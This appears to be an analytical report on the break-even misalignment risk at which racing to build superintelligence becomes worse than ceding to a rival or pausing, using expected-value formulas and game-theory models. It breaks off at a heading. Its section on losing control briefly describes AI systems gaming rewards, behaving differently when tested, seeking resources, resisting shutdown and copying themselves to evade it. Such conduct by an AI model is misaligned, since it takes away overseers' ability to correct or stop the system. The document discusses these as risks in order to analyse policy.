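# The Misalignment Risk at Which Winning an AI Race Becomes Worse Than Losing It

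## The choice between a risky victory and a rival's victory

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Some strategists expect the first country that builds it to dominate all the others, and they urge their own government to get there first. Many AI researchers fear that any country that builds it could lose control of it, and that human extinction could follow. A government that believes both has a hard choice. If it hurries, it may win the race and then lose control of the system. If it holds back, a rival may win, or the rival may lose control of its own system, which would be no better for anyone.

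The break-even probability is the risk of losing control above which hurrying becomes the worse choice. It depends on how bad one thinks the rival's victory would be. Someone who regards that victory as a disappointment will want to stop racing at a fairly low risk, while someone who regards it as the end of everything worth having may accept a very high one.

### Why the first builder might dominate

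The prize is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes him as describing advantages sufficient for their holder "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing mostly use other terms. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of a "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz takes these terms to mean the same thing.

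A head start in a technology rarely lets one state dominate the others. When a technology spreads gradually through economies, as in the Industrial Revolution, other states can keep up well enough to defend themselves. Katzke and Futerman (2024) therefore argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would have to meet two conditions to give a state dominance. It would have to bring a sudden leap in military capability, because rivals would notice a gradual increase and either match it or attack to stop it. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, because no state can dominate a rival that can still destroy its cities.

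The case for a sudden leap depends on AI doing AI research. Once AI systems can replace human researchers, they can build better systems, which do the research faster, and a laboratory can run as many copies as its computers allow. Researchers call the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead equals five years of progress at the old rate.

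Some analysts worry that such a system could undermine deterrence by finding an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that lets nothing through. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a state with those means could make its lead permanent by shutting down every other AI programme through threats or force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a lead of that size is less likely than racers suppose, because rivals could first steal the leading model, or sabotage or bomb the data centre that houses it.

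### Why the builder might lose control

Developers train an AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. In reinforcement learning, a central method, the developer rewards the system for results that look right, but the reward is only a stand-in for what people want. Rendall and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. The system may find a route to the reward that its makers never intended, and there is already evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to get it. Or the system may behave well throughout training for reasons nobody can see, since many different goals would produce the same good behaviour, and then act differently once in use. Testing is a limited safeguard because the leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust what they do.

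Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its makers intended. In a weak system, someone can fix it. It becomes loss of control when the system is so capable that nobody can correct or stop it any longer. More resources help with almost any goal, and being switched off prevents almost any goal from being achieved, so a capable system has reason to seek resources and avoid shutdown. It need not be conscious or hostile to anybody. Stephen Hawking compared such a system to the builders of a hydroelectric project, who flood an anthill without hating ants. Switching the system off may not help if it has already copied itself across the internet or can persuade people to leave it running.

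None of this is certain to happen. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be very confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the main reason to race, the belief that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, is also a reason to think racing is dangerous. A system that can overpower every other country's armed forces can presumably overpower its owner's, so losing control of it would do the worst possible damage. A decisive advantage also requires a sudden leap in capability, which is when engineers have the least time to develop new methods of control and the old ones are least likely to work. Anyone who finds the argument for dominance convincing should therefore raise their estimate of the danger.

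The race itself adds to the risk of misalignment. Rendall and colleagues expect competition to shorten the time available for safety research and to draw money and staff away from it. Rivals who keep secrets from each other will also find it harder to work on safety together. Aschenbrenner argues instead that a country with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make the system safe, which a country in a close race cannot do. This is a fair point about large leads, but it depends on the leading country choosing to use its lead that way, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the present American administration would.

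### Three options and four outcomes

A state in this position can race, cede, or join a pause. If it races, it develops superintelligence as fast as it must to get there before its rival, sacrificing some safety. If it cedes, it stops trying to be first while the rival continues. In a pause, both sides stop or delay. A government can decide on its own to race or cede, but a pause requires the rival to take part. A government that stops while its rival continues has ceded.

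Racing can end in a safe victory for one's own side or in loss of control. Ceding can end in a safe victory for the rival or also in loss of control, because the rival may be no better at controlling its system. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this a public cost because an uncontrolled superintelligence threatens both the country that built it and its rival. The comparison therefore needs two probabilities. Own risk, p_o, is the probability of loss of control if one's own side races and arrives first. The rival's risk, p_r, is the probability of loss of control if one's own side cedes and the rival arrives first. Anyone who says "better us than them, we would at least be careful" is claiming that p_o is smaller than p_r, which may not be true after a hard race.

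| Outcome | Value | Choice that can lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Own safe victory | 1 | Racing |
| Rival's safe victory | v | Ceding |
| Loss of control | 0 | Racing or ceding |
| Nobody builds superintelligence | n | Joint pause |

This simplification favours racing because it leaves out three risks. A state that races may still come second, and Roussel and colleagues give each side a probability of winning that depends on how far ahead it starts. Racing may also provoke a war, since a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a motive to strike the data centres first. Even if the winner controls its system, Katzke and Futerman fear that the few people in charge of it would hold more power than a democracy could check.

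### Putting values on the outcomes

Decision theorists compare uncertain options by their expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

Suppose a traveller wants to get home tonight. The plane would get her home for dinner, but the airline cancels this flight one evening in five, and then she would have to spend the night in the terminal. The train always runs and would get her home at midnight. She scores dinner at home as 1 and the night in the terminal as 0, so the plane is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. If she scores getting home at midnight as 0.7, she should fly, and if she scores it as 0.9, she should take the train. She therefore can't decide from the cancellation rate alone, and another traveller facing the same rate could choose differently without making a mistake.

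The scale for the race likewise assigns 0 to loss of control and 1 to one's own safe victory. A rival's safe victory has the value v, and a world in which nobody builds superintelligence has the value n. The choice of 0 and 1 is a convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and changes no decision. The value v represents a preference. A judge who sets v at 0.7 considers a certain safe victory for the rival exactly as acceptable as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of one's own safe victory and a 30 per cent chance of loss of control. This preference cannot be measured or derived from better data about AI, although facts about how the rival would use its power should influence it.

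People's answers differ enormously. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which Rendall and colleagues cite by way of an earlier paper on AI strategy, implies a negative v, since it means defeat is worse than annihilation. Katzke and Futerman describe a state that cares about its own survival above all and considers being at an enemy's mercy no better than extinction, so its v is 0. They also quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought slavery under the Nazis was preferable to risking that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere. If he thought that risk was small, his v was close to 1. People could disagree just as much about n. It could even exceed 1 for someone who would prefer that nobody, including their own government, ever had such a machine.

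Authors who use other scores can usually be translated. Roussel and colleagues score a safe win as 1, a safe loss as 1 − W and catastrophe as −C. Here W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 to 1, and C is the cost of an uncontrolled system. Adding C to each score and dividing by 1 + C moves catastrophe to 0, leaves the win at 1, and gives

v = (1 − W + C) / (1 + C).

In a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), a catastrophe cost of 1 yields a v of 0.5, and a cost of 9 yields a v of 0.9. On the common scale, thinking worse of the catastrophe is therefore equivalent to thinking better of the rival's victory. The formula never gives a v below 0, so the model can't represent a government that prefers catastrophe to a rival's victory.

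### Two questions that people confuse

"Should we race?" can mean either "Is racing better than letting the rival win?" or "Is racing better than a pause that both sides keep?" Public argument often confuses the two. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. The objection may be right about ceding the race to China, but it doesn't weaken the case for a joint pause.

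An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how much the decision to build depends on the alternative. The United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 per cent. If it refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as extinction whether or not China keeps control. Suppose also that the US government wants only to survive as an independent state, so that a world without superintelligence is as good as victory and n is 1. Building is then worth 0.9 and refraining 0.8, so the government builds, as Katzke and Futerman conclude it would. If an agreement with good enough inspections ruled out a Chinese project, refraining would be worth 1 and the government should not build, even though its preferences and its estimate of its own risk would be the same.

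Roussel and colleagues calculate separate thresholds for a state whose rival pauses and for one whose rival races. The break-even probability, p*, is the level of a state's own misalignment risk at which racing and the alternative have equal expected value. A figure for p* therefore means little unless the reader knows whether the alternative is ceding the race or a joint pause.

### The United States and China in late 2026

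Most published estimates treat the United States as the state that must decide and China as the rival. The United States is ahead, but the size of its lead depends on how it is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on 3 December the best Chinese model that anyone could download was 93 days behind the American models sold to the public, though laboratories may have stronger private models. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), puts the American lead at six to nine months and the advantage in computing capacity at roughly seven to one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the computing advantage at nine to one. It is less clear whether China is racing for superintelligence at all. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it is, and warn that American talk of a race could start one.

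## The break-even formula and the cases in which there is no break-even

Suppose the American lead is so large that the United States is certain to win if it races. Racing can then end in a safe victory, worth 1, or in loss of control, worth 0, and its expected value is just the chance of keeping control:

value of racing = 1 × (1 − p_o) + 0 × p_o = 1 − p_o.

If the United States cedes, China arrives first and keeps control with probability 1 − p_r. That outcome is worth v to the United States, and loss of control is again worth 0:

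value of ceding = v × (1 − p_r) + 0 × p_r = v(1 − p_r).

At the break-even probability the two values are equal, so 1 − p* = v(1 − p_r), and therefore

p* = 1 − v(1 − p_r).

A state does better to race if the misalignment risk is below p* and to cede if it is above. The derivation and the numbers calculated from it are original to this report.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state which races runs a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the rival's risk is also 15 per cent, the threshold depends only on v:

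| Value of the rival's safe victory (v) | Value of ceding | Break-even own risk (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 19% |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.425 | 57.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Four advisers could agree on every technical fact about AI and still give these four answers. An adviser who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as good as an American one would give up the race at about a 20% risk of catastrophe, while one who thinks it would be half as good would keep racing at a 50% risk.

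### How much extra risk is worth taking

Subtracting the rival's risk from both sides of the formula gives the extra risk a state should accept in order to be the winner:

p* − p_r = (1 − v)(1 − p_r).

The factor 1 − v is what the state gains if its own safe victory replaces the rival's. The state makes this gain only if the rival would have won without losing control of its AI, and the chance of that is 1 − p_r. With v at 0.8 and the rival's risk at 15 per cent, the extra risk worth accepting is 0.2 × 0.85, or 17 percentage points, which raises the threshold from 15 to 32 per cent.

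The decision therefore depends on the gap between the two risks, and the level of either one is a poor guide. Take a government with a v of 0.95. If its own risk is 10 per cent and the rival's is 1 per cent, racing is worth 0.90 and ceding 0.94, so it should cede. If its own risk is 61 per cent and the rival's is 60 per cent, racing is worth 0.39 and ceding 0.38, so it should race, even though it will probably cause a catastrophe. In both cases somebody builds superintelligence whatever the government does, so it can only choose whether the world runs its own risk or the rival's.

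The level of risk has some effect, because the acceptable gap narrows as the rival's risk rises. At a v of 0.8, the gap is 17 percentage points when the rival's risk is 15 per cent, 8 points when it is 60 per cent and 2 points when it is 90 per cent. A government should race if (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_r) is greater than v. If v is 0.8, it should race as long as its own chance of keeping control is more than four-fifths of its rival's. The level of its own risk matters much more when the alternative is a joint pause, because a pause would spare the world both sides' risks.

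### When no risk is too high

Many people assume that both sides run the same risk, because they think the difficulty lies in the technology and not in the people building it. If that shared risk is p, racing is worth 1 − p and ceding is worth v(1 − p). Racing is therefore better whenever v is below 1 and p is below 100 per cent, so there is no break-even. Even if both sides have a 95 per cent chance of losing control, racing is worth 0.05 and ceding, at a v of 0.8, is worth 0.04. The choice matters only in the remaining 5 per cent of cases, where racing means that one's own side wins.

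The advantage in this example is only 0.01, so modest drawbacks to racing could reverse it. If a rival with nobody chasing it would take a few years longer, people would have those years to live before a probable catastrophe, and a government might well value them at more than 0.01. If racing brings a chance q of a war as bad as loss of control, it is worth (1 − q)(1 − p), and at a v of 0.8 a 20 per cent chance of war removes its advantage whatever the shared risk is.

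There is also no break-even if v is zero or negative. At a v of 0, ceding is worth nothing, and racing is worth something unless loss of control is certain. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, similarly argues that a nation that comes second in the race has no chance of control, so even a slim chance of controlling its own system is better. He also derives from a formal model that the size of a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision. Anyone who accepts the verbal argument has to accept that living under a foreign superpower is as bad as everybody dying. Many people who fear a rival's victory would not go that far, and at a v of only 0.2 the threshold falls from 100 to 83 per cent.

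When v is negative, racing beats ceding even if loss of control is certain. At a v of −0.5, with the rival's risk at 15 per cent, the formula puts p* at 142.5 per cent, which is higher than any probability can be. A government with this preference would knowingly build a system it could not control rather than let the rival win. It should also hope that the rival is careless about safety, because a safer rival makes ceding worse. Cutting the rival's risk from 15 to 5 per cent lowers the value of ceding from −0.425 to −0.475. People who call a rival's victory worse than extinction rarely consider these implications. If they would not want the rival to lose control of its system, their v is not negative.

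A contributor to the forum thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win* (x risk is existential risk, the risk of extinction or something as final) says that some people fear enslavement under the Chinese Communist Party, and accepts that a future of vast suffering would be far worse than no future. The same contributor doesn't expect an all-powerful American government to turn out well either. That affects the threshold because v is the value of the rival's victory divided by the value of one's own, so a low opinion of China raises the threshold only if the opinion of one's own side is higher. Suppose someone scores the best imaginable outcome at 100, an American victory at 50 and a Chinese one at 40. Their v is 40/50, or 0.8, the same as for an optimist who scores the two victories at 100 and 80.

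A person may also prefer the rival to win. One commenter on the essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* leans slightly towards a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, despite a family history of trouble with it. If v is 1.1 and the rival's risk is 15 per cent, an American with this view should stop racing when the American project's risk reaches 6.5 per cent. If v is 1.2, the threshold falls below zero, so no American project could be safe enough to justify racing.

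### When the two sides are not equally safe

If the rival is more likely to lose control, a state has a second reason to race, which holds even for someone who does not care who wins. At a v of 1 the formula reduces to p* = p_r, so the safer side should build the system. In general the advantage of racing over ceding splits into two parts:

(1 − p_o) − v(1 − p_r) = (p_r − p_o) + (1 − v)(1 − p_r).

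The term p_r − p_o is the gain from having the more careful builder, and (1 − v)(1 − p_r) is the gain from having the preferred winner. The second term equals the extra risk worth accepting.

Another contributor to the same forum thread tentatively weighted these reasons, attributing about two-fifths of the harm of a Chinese victory to a higher risk of takeover by a misaligned AI and three-fifths to a worse future without a takeover. An own risk of 15 per cent, a rival's risk of 25 per cent and a v of 0.8 would produce exactly that split, with 0.10 of the loss coming from the higher risk and 0.15 from the worse future. A third participant complained that the same people gave the safety reason to some audiences and the values reason to others.

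A government that mainly fears Chinese carelessness could share its safety research with China. If that cut China's risk from 25 to 15 per cent, the value of ceding would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 and the threshold would fall from 40 to 32 per cent. A government that mainly fears Chinese rule would benefit much less from the same policy, and not at all if v is negative.

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* gives both reasons for wanting an American lead. It predicts that a Chinese leading project would put less effort into preventing an AI takeover than an American one, and that the resulting future would be fairly good for most people but miss most of the value it could have had. But it also points out that a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing recklessly. Part of the extra danger would then come from the close race and would disappear if the United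 States ceded. In the formula, p_r therefore has to be the risk China would run with no American competitor.

It is possible that China is the safer side. *China won't win the AI race*, a 2026 forum post, raises this possibility in response to the political scientist Victor Shih's discussion of the Chinese system. A party preoccupied with holding on to power has a strong reason to see a rogue superintelligence as a threat to its rule, and the post suggests that the party plans to place officials in companies and agencies to watch for one. Those officials might be no use, since anyone who reports a problem risks a reputation as a troublemaker, and the post brings up Chernobyl. Still, suppose the risk is 10 per cent if China builds the system and 30 per cent if America does. At a v of 0.8, racing is worth 0.70 and ceding 0.72, so letting China build the system is slightly better even for an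 American who much prefers an American victory. The post reports a firm gut reaction against this kind of conclusion.

### When the state may lose the race

A state that races can still come second. Let w be its chance of winning, and let p_r' be the rival's risk when the rival wins against an opponent who was racing too. Racing is then worth

w(1 − p_o) + (1 − w)v(1 − p_r'),

and setting this equal to the value of ceding gives

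p* = 1 − v[(1 − p_r) − (1 − w)(1 − p_r')] / w.

Suppose the state has a 60 per cent chance of winning and a v of 0.8. The rival would run a 15 per cent risk if left alone, but 25 per cent in a race, because it hurries. Ceding is worth 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. Losing the race is worth 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 and happens four times in ten, so it adds 0.24 to the value of racing. For racing to match ceding, winning must contribute the other 0.44. Since the state wins six times in ten, its chance of keeping control must be at least 0.44 / 0.6, or 73 per cent. The threshold is therefore about 27 per cent, compared with 32 per cent when victory was certain.

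Doubt about winning does not by itself lower the threshold. If the rival runs the same risk either way, w drops out and the formula returns to 1 − v(1 − p_r). A state that races and loses is then no worse off than if it had ceded, so even a small chance of winning is free. What lowers the threshold is the extra danger the race creates on the rival's side, which the state suffers whenever it loses. The reduction is easier to see on its own:

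v × (p_r' − p_r) × (1 − w) / w.

The last factor is the odds against winning, so it lowers the threshold most for the weaker competitor. If the state's chance of winning falls to 20 per cent and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to zero. The state should then stay out even if its own system would be perfectly safe, because entering would mainly make the probable winner hurry.

A government that thinks it can only gain by competing is assuming that its rival will not respond. In *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, Mateusz argues that an American push for dominance could provoke China into a matching project, and that both sides would then cut corners. He also separates two claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one. The first is that the United States would end the race better off than China, and the second is that it would end up better off than if it had followed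 some other strategy. Only the second bears on the decision, because a country can win the race and still be worse off than it would have been under another strategy.

The argument from equal risks is also weaker when the outcome of the race is uncertain. Suppose both sides run a 25 per cent risk if they race, and the rival would run a 15 per cent risk if left alone. If v is 0.8 and each side is equally likely to win, racing is worth 0.675 and ceding is worth 0.68, so ceding is slightly better even though the two racers are equally dangerous. The rule that equal risks always favour racing holds only if a side's risk when racing equals its rival's risk when left alone, and if competing does not make the rival more dangerous.

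None of this gives a government whose v is 0 a reason to stop racing, since any chance of winning is better than nothing. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis from IAPS, a takeover by a misaligned American system would be no better for China than American dominance. If Beijing sees the two as equally bad, it should keep racing even from far behind, no matter how much more dangerous that makes the American project. If it finds American dominance clearly preferable to extinction, being far behind is a reason to drop out.

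### "If it is misaligned, it does not matter who builds it"

This slogan describes the outcome correctly, which is why loss of control scores 0 whichever side causes it. As an argument against racing, however, it leaves out the futures in which somebody keeps control and the possibility that one builder is more likely than the other to produce a misaligned system. It supports ceding the race only if one's own risk exceeds the rival's by more than (1 − v)(1 − p_r).

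Those who use the slogan often believe that loss of control is close to certain for everybody. Mateusz quotes a writer who calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. If every risk in the formula is 100 per cent, racing and ceding are both worth 0, because the winner's system would kill everyone whichever side built it. There is then no reason to prefer racing or ceding, and a joint pause is the only one of the three options that helps.

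Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the argument this way. In *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), an interview with Jon Bateman for the Carnegie Endowment, he says that all countries share an interest in not racing to be the first to lose control. He also rejects the gamble at much lower odds of disaster. If a bridge had a 25 per cent chance of collapsing, he says, the city would close it and build a better one.

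The comparison fits a city that controls all its bridges, but ceding is more like closing one bridge when a neighbour is about to march the whole population across another. With a v of 0.8 and a rival's risk of 15 per cent, the threshold is 32 per cent, so a state with a 25 per cent risk that had to choose between racing and ceding should race. Soares does not accept that choice. He wants all the major powers to stop, with monitoring to verify it. If a country carries on regardless, he would begin with non-violent sabotage, like the Stuxnet computer virus that set back Iran's nuclear programme, and keep force as a last resort. A state that can stop its rival's project has a better alternative to racing than ceding, so its threshold is lower than the formula gives.

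*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, reports Chinese experts as saying that the winner of a race cannot escape the risks of AI. This is true, even though a country that is behind has an obvious interest in saying it to the one that is ahead. It gives the United States a reason to cooperate, but it doesn't give either country a reason to drop out alone.

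### "Better us than them"

Anyone whose v is below 1 should agree with the slogan "better us than them" when both victories would be safe, since their own is worth 1 and the rival's is worth v. But the decision also depends on the risks, because racing is worth 1 − p_o and ceding is worth v(1 − p_r). If a government has a v of 0.95, an own risk of 25 per cent and a rival's risk of 15 per cent, it is right to agree with the slogan but would do better to cede, since racing is worth 0.75 and ceding 0.81. To justify racing, it also has to believe that the extra risk if it wins is smaller than the benefit of being the winner.

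In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gives two reasons to believe it. He warns that authoritarian states could use superintelligence to conquer the world and enforce total control at home, which makes v low. He also argues that a comfortable lead leaves time for safety work, which would lower p_o, but a country in a tight race has no such lead, and he thinks the danger is greatest in a tight race.

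American officials mostly treat p_o as negligible. Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that in September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies can regulate themselves. In the same week, according to Chen, President Trump dismissed critics of AI as people who bring up scenarios that will not happen. If he is right, p_o is close to zero and almost any preference for an American victory is enough to justify racing. The slogan then depends on a claim about engineering, which evidence about the Chinese government cannot establish.

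Dario Amodei does not treat the risk as negligible. In September 2026 he called on AI companies to slow their rate of advance, and in the same essay he described a Chinese lead as a grave danger to the world. This fear of China is compatible with his warning that AI could escape human control, though Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction. Someone who thinks that p_o is alarmingly high, but that v is low enough to put p* higher still, would want to stay ahead while cutting the risk as far as the lead allows. Bauschard raises a stronger objection by asking why the United States would still control AI that had become powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Katzke and Futerman make the same argument, and Amodei needs an answer to it if his p_o is to stay below the threshold.

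## Game-theory models of the decision to race

The break-even formula takes the rival's behaviour as given, but governments consider each other's likely choices when making their own. Game theory models such decisions mathematically. A modeller lists each side's options, assigns each side a payoff for every combination of options, and looks for equilibria, which are combinations where neither side can get a higher payoff by changing only its own choice.

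Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of a race to superintelligence, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed, and a disaster becomes more likely the less safety the winner kept. How much a team will give up depends on its "enmity", a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. On the common scale, v is therefore 1 minus the enmity and cannot fall below 0. Later models keep the tradeoff between safety and speed, and differ mainly in how they score a disaster and in what a state can do instead of racing.

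### Why a shared catastrophe may deter nobody

Tan models the last stage of a race, when two states must decide whether to deploy a system that might escape control. The first to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of a safe system, S is the follower's share of it, π is the probability that the system is safe, D is the damage a catastrophe does to each side, and I is the leader's cost of building. Tan expects S to be close to zero.

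The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs because an uncontrolled system harms the follower as much as the leader. When a government subtracts one payoff from the other to see which role it prefers, the term cancels, leaving (1 − 2S)πV − I, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect the choice.

Suppose V is 50, π is 0.8, D is 400, I is 8 and the follower gets no share. Leading is worth 40 − 80 − 8 = −48 and following is worth −80, so each state wants to lead. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, leading is worth −128 and following is worth −160, so leading is still better by 32.

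Both numbers are negative, so both states would be better off if nobody deployed anything. Tan calls this the "suicide region", where the system is valuable enough to make leading better than following but not valuable enough to justify its risks. With these numbers, the region runs from a V of 10 to a V of 110. Only the upper limit depends on the damage D. Doubling D raises it to 210, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

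Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state keeps the peace by not attacking. The worse the war would be, the more a state gains by waiting. In his race, a state that waits gets the catastrophe anyway, because its rival deploys. The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy. Tan defends it by saying that his model describes a race already under way, in which the other side's acceleration is the default. If both states held back, each would get 0, which is much better than −48. The suicide region is therefore also the region in which a joint pause is better than racing.

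He doubts that a voluntary pause would last, because it doesn't change the payoffs. He would rather change them, and one of his proposals is a treaty that guarantees the follower a share of the winnings. In the example, the share would have to be about 48 per cent to eliminate the suicide region. On the common scale, such a treaty would raise v. But a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could break the treaty, and the follower knows this.

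Tan's formal model also treats defeat as less bad than his prose does. He writes that the second mover loses its sovereignty, but when S is zero, a safe victory for the rival gives the follower a payoff of 0, the same as if nobody had built anything. On the common scale, that makes v equal to D / (V + D), or 0.89 in the example. The cancellation still holds, because it requires only that v be below 1. But accepting the model does not commit a reader to the view that a rival's victory is as bad as extinction.

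### When following is better than leading

The catastrophe cancels only if both sides are equally likely to cause it. Tan drops this assumption in a second version of the model, in which a state believes that its own system would be safe with probability π_self and the rival's with probability π_rival. With no share for the follower, the advantage of leading becomes

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival).

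Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium", the damage a state expects to prevent by beating a more careless rival. It grows with D, so the people most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry, provided they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who all run AI companies, though they cannot all be safer than their rivals.

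The premium can just as well be negative. If the rival is the safer builder, a state does better to follow whenever

D(π_rival − π_self) > π_self V − I.

With the earlier numbers and a rival system that is safe with probability 0.8, following becomes better once the state's own risk passes 27 per cent, or 21 per cent if D is ten times larger. The size of the catastrophe now matters a great deal, and a larger one weakens the case for racing. As D grows, the acceptable risk above the rival's shrinks towards zero, until the choice depends only on whose system is safer. The break-even formula gives 29 per cent rather than 27 for the first case because it ignores the cost of building.

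A state may do better by following even if it thinks its rival is no more competent. Tan models the probability that a system is safe as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on research and λ is the rate of learning. If two years of research make a system safe with a probability of 80 per cent, three years raise that to 91 per cent. In his basic model, the rival deploys at the same moment the leader would have, so holding back gains no safety. But suppose an equally skilled rival would take the third year if nobody were chasing it. Following is then worth −36 and leading −48.

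### How bad must a catastrophe be before a pause pays?

Roussel and colleagues let each of two states race or pause, and then calculate how bad a catastrophe must be before pausing is the better choice. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assign a 15 per cent risk of losing control to a state that races and wins, and they assume that a state that pauses and wins is certain to keep control. Pausing is slower, but if both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and does so safely. This outcome therefore differs from the world without superintelligence, which has the value n.

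The frontrunner's chance of winning, if both sides make the same choice, is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

The capability gap Δ measures how far ahead a state is, and σ measures how much luck affects the outcome. When σ is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory, and when σ is large, a lead matters less. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formula one state always wins. If only one state races, its effective capability rises by 1 − s, where s is the probability that a racing winner keeps control (0.85). If two states are otherwise equal and σ is 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time and the one that pauses wins 18 per cent.

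With W for the winner's advantage and C for the cost of an uncontrolled system, a state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s_own − (1 − s_own)C] + P(lose) × [s_rival(1 − W) − (1 − s_rival)C].

The results for two equal states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1, σ = 0.1) are:

| Own choice | Rival's choice | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
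| Pause | Race | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |
| Race | Race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who betray each other although both would do better by staying silent. When C is 5, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag together, but who will each settle for a rabbit if they expect the other to wander off. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria, and mutual pausing is better for both states. When C is 10, a state should pause even if its rival races.

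Two thresholds separate these cases. A pause pays when the rival also pauses if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1,

and it pays when the rival races if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)(1 − P) / (1 − s) − 1.

B is (1 − s)/σ, and P is now the state's own chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. For two equal states, the first threshold is 1.6 and the second is 8.9.

Against a pausing rival, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points, from 50 per cent, and creates a 12.3 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing therefore stops being worthwhile when the catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing is a much worse choice against a racing rival. It lowers the state's chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18 per cent, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win and its win carries its own risk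 of catastrophe.

Racers have more reason for restraint when luck plays a larger part in the outcome. With σ at 0.2, cutting corners gives less of an advantage, and the thresholds fall to 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller prize also encourages restraint. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1), the thresholds are 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues sort the possible situations into four "worlds". Two equal states pass through three of them as C rises. In the first, Preemption, both states race. In the second, Trust, both would like a joint pause, but each will race if it expects the other to. In the third, Safe Harmony, both pause.

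The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when one side is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would win nine times out of ten if both made the same choice, and C is 2. The frontrunner should then pause even if the laggard races, because pausing is worth 0.57 to it and racing 0.47. Its lead is big enough to absorb the delay. The laggard still races, since doing so raises its chance of winning from 10 to 33 per cent. If the United States is this far ahead, the model implies that it has good reason to pause even though China has good reason to race. This is roughly the opposite of the usual advice that a leader must not slow down.

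On the common scale, the joint-pause threshold of 1.6 corresponds to a v of 0.61 and the unilateral threshold of 8.9 to a v of 0.90. The second figure is consistent with the rule that nobody should cede at equal risks, because a state that cedes never wins, whereas a state that pauses in this model still wins 18 per cent of the time, with a perfectly safe system.

### When more danger makes a pause less attractive

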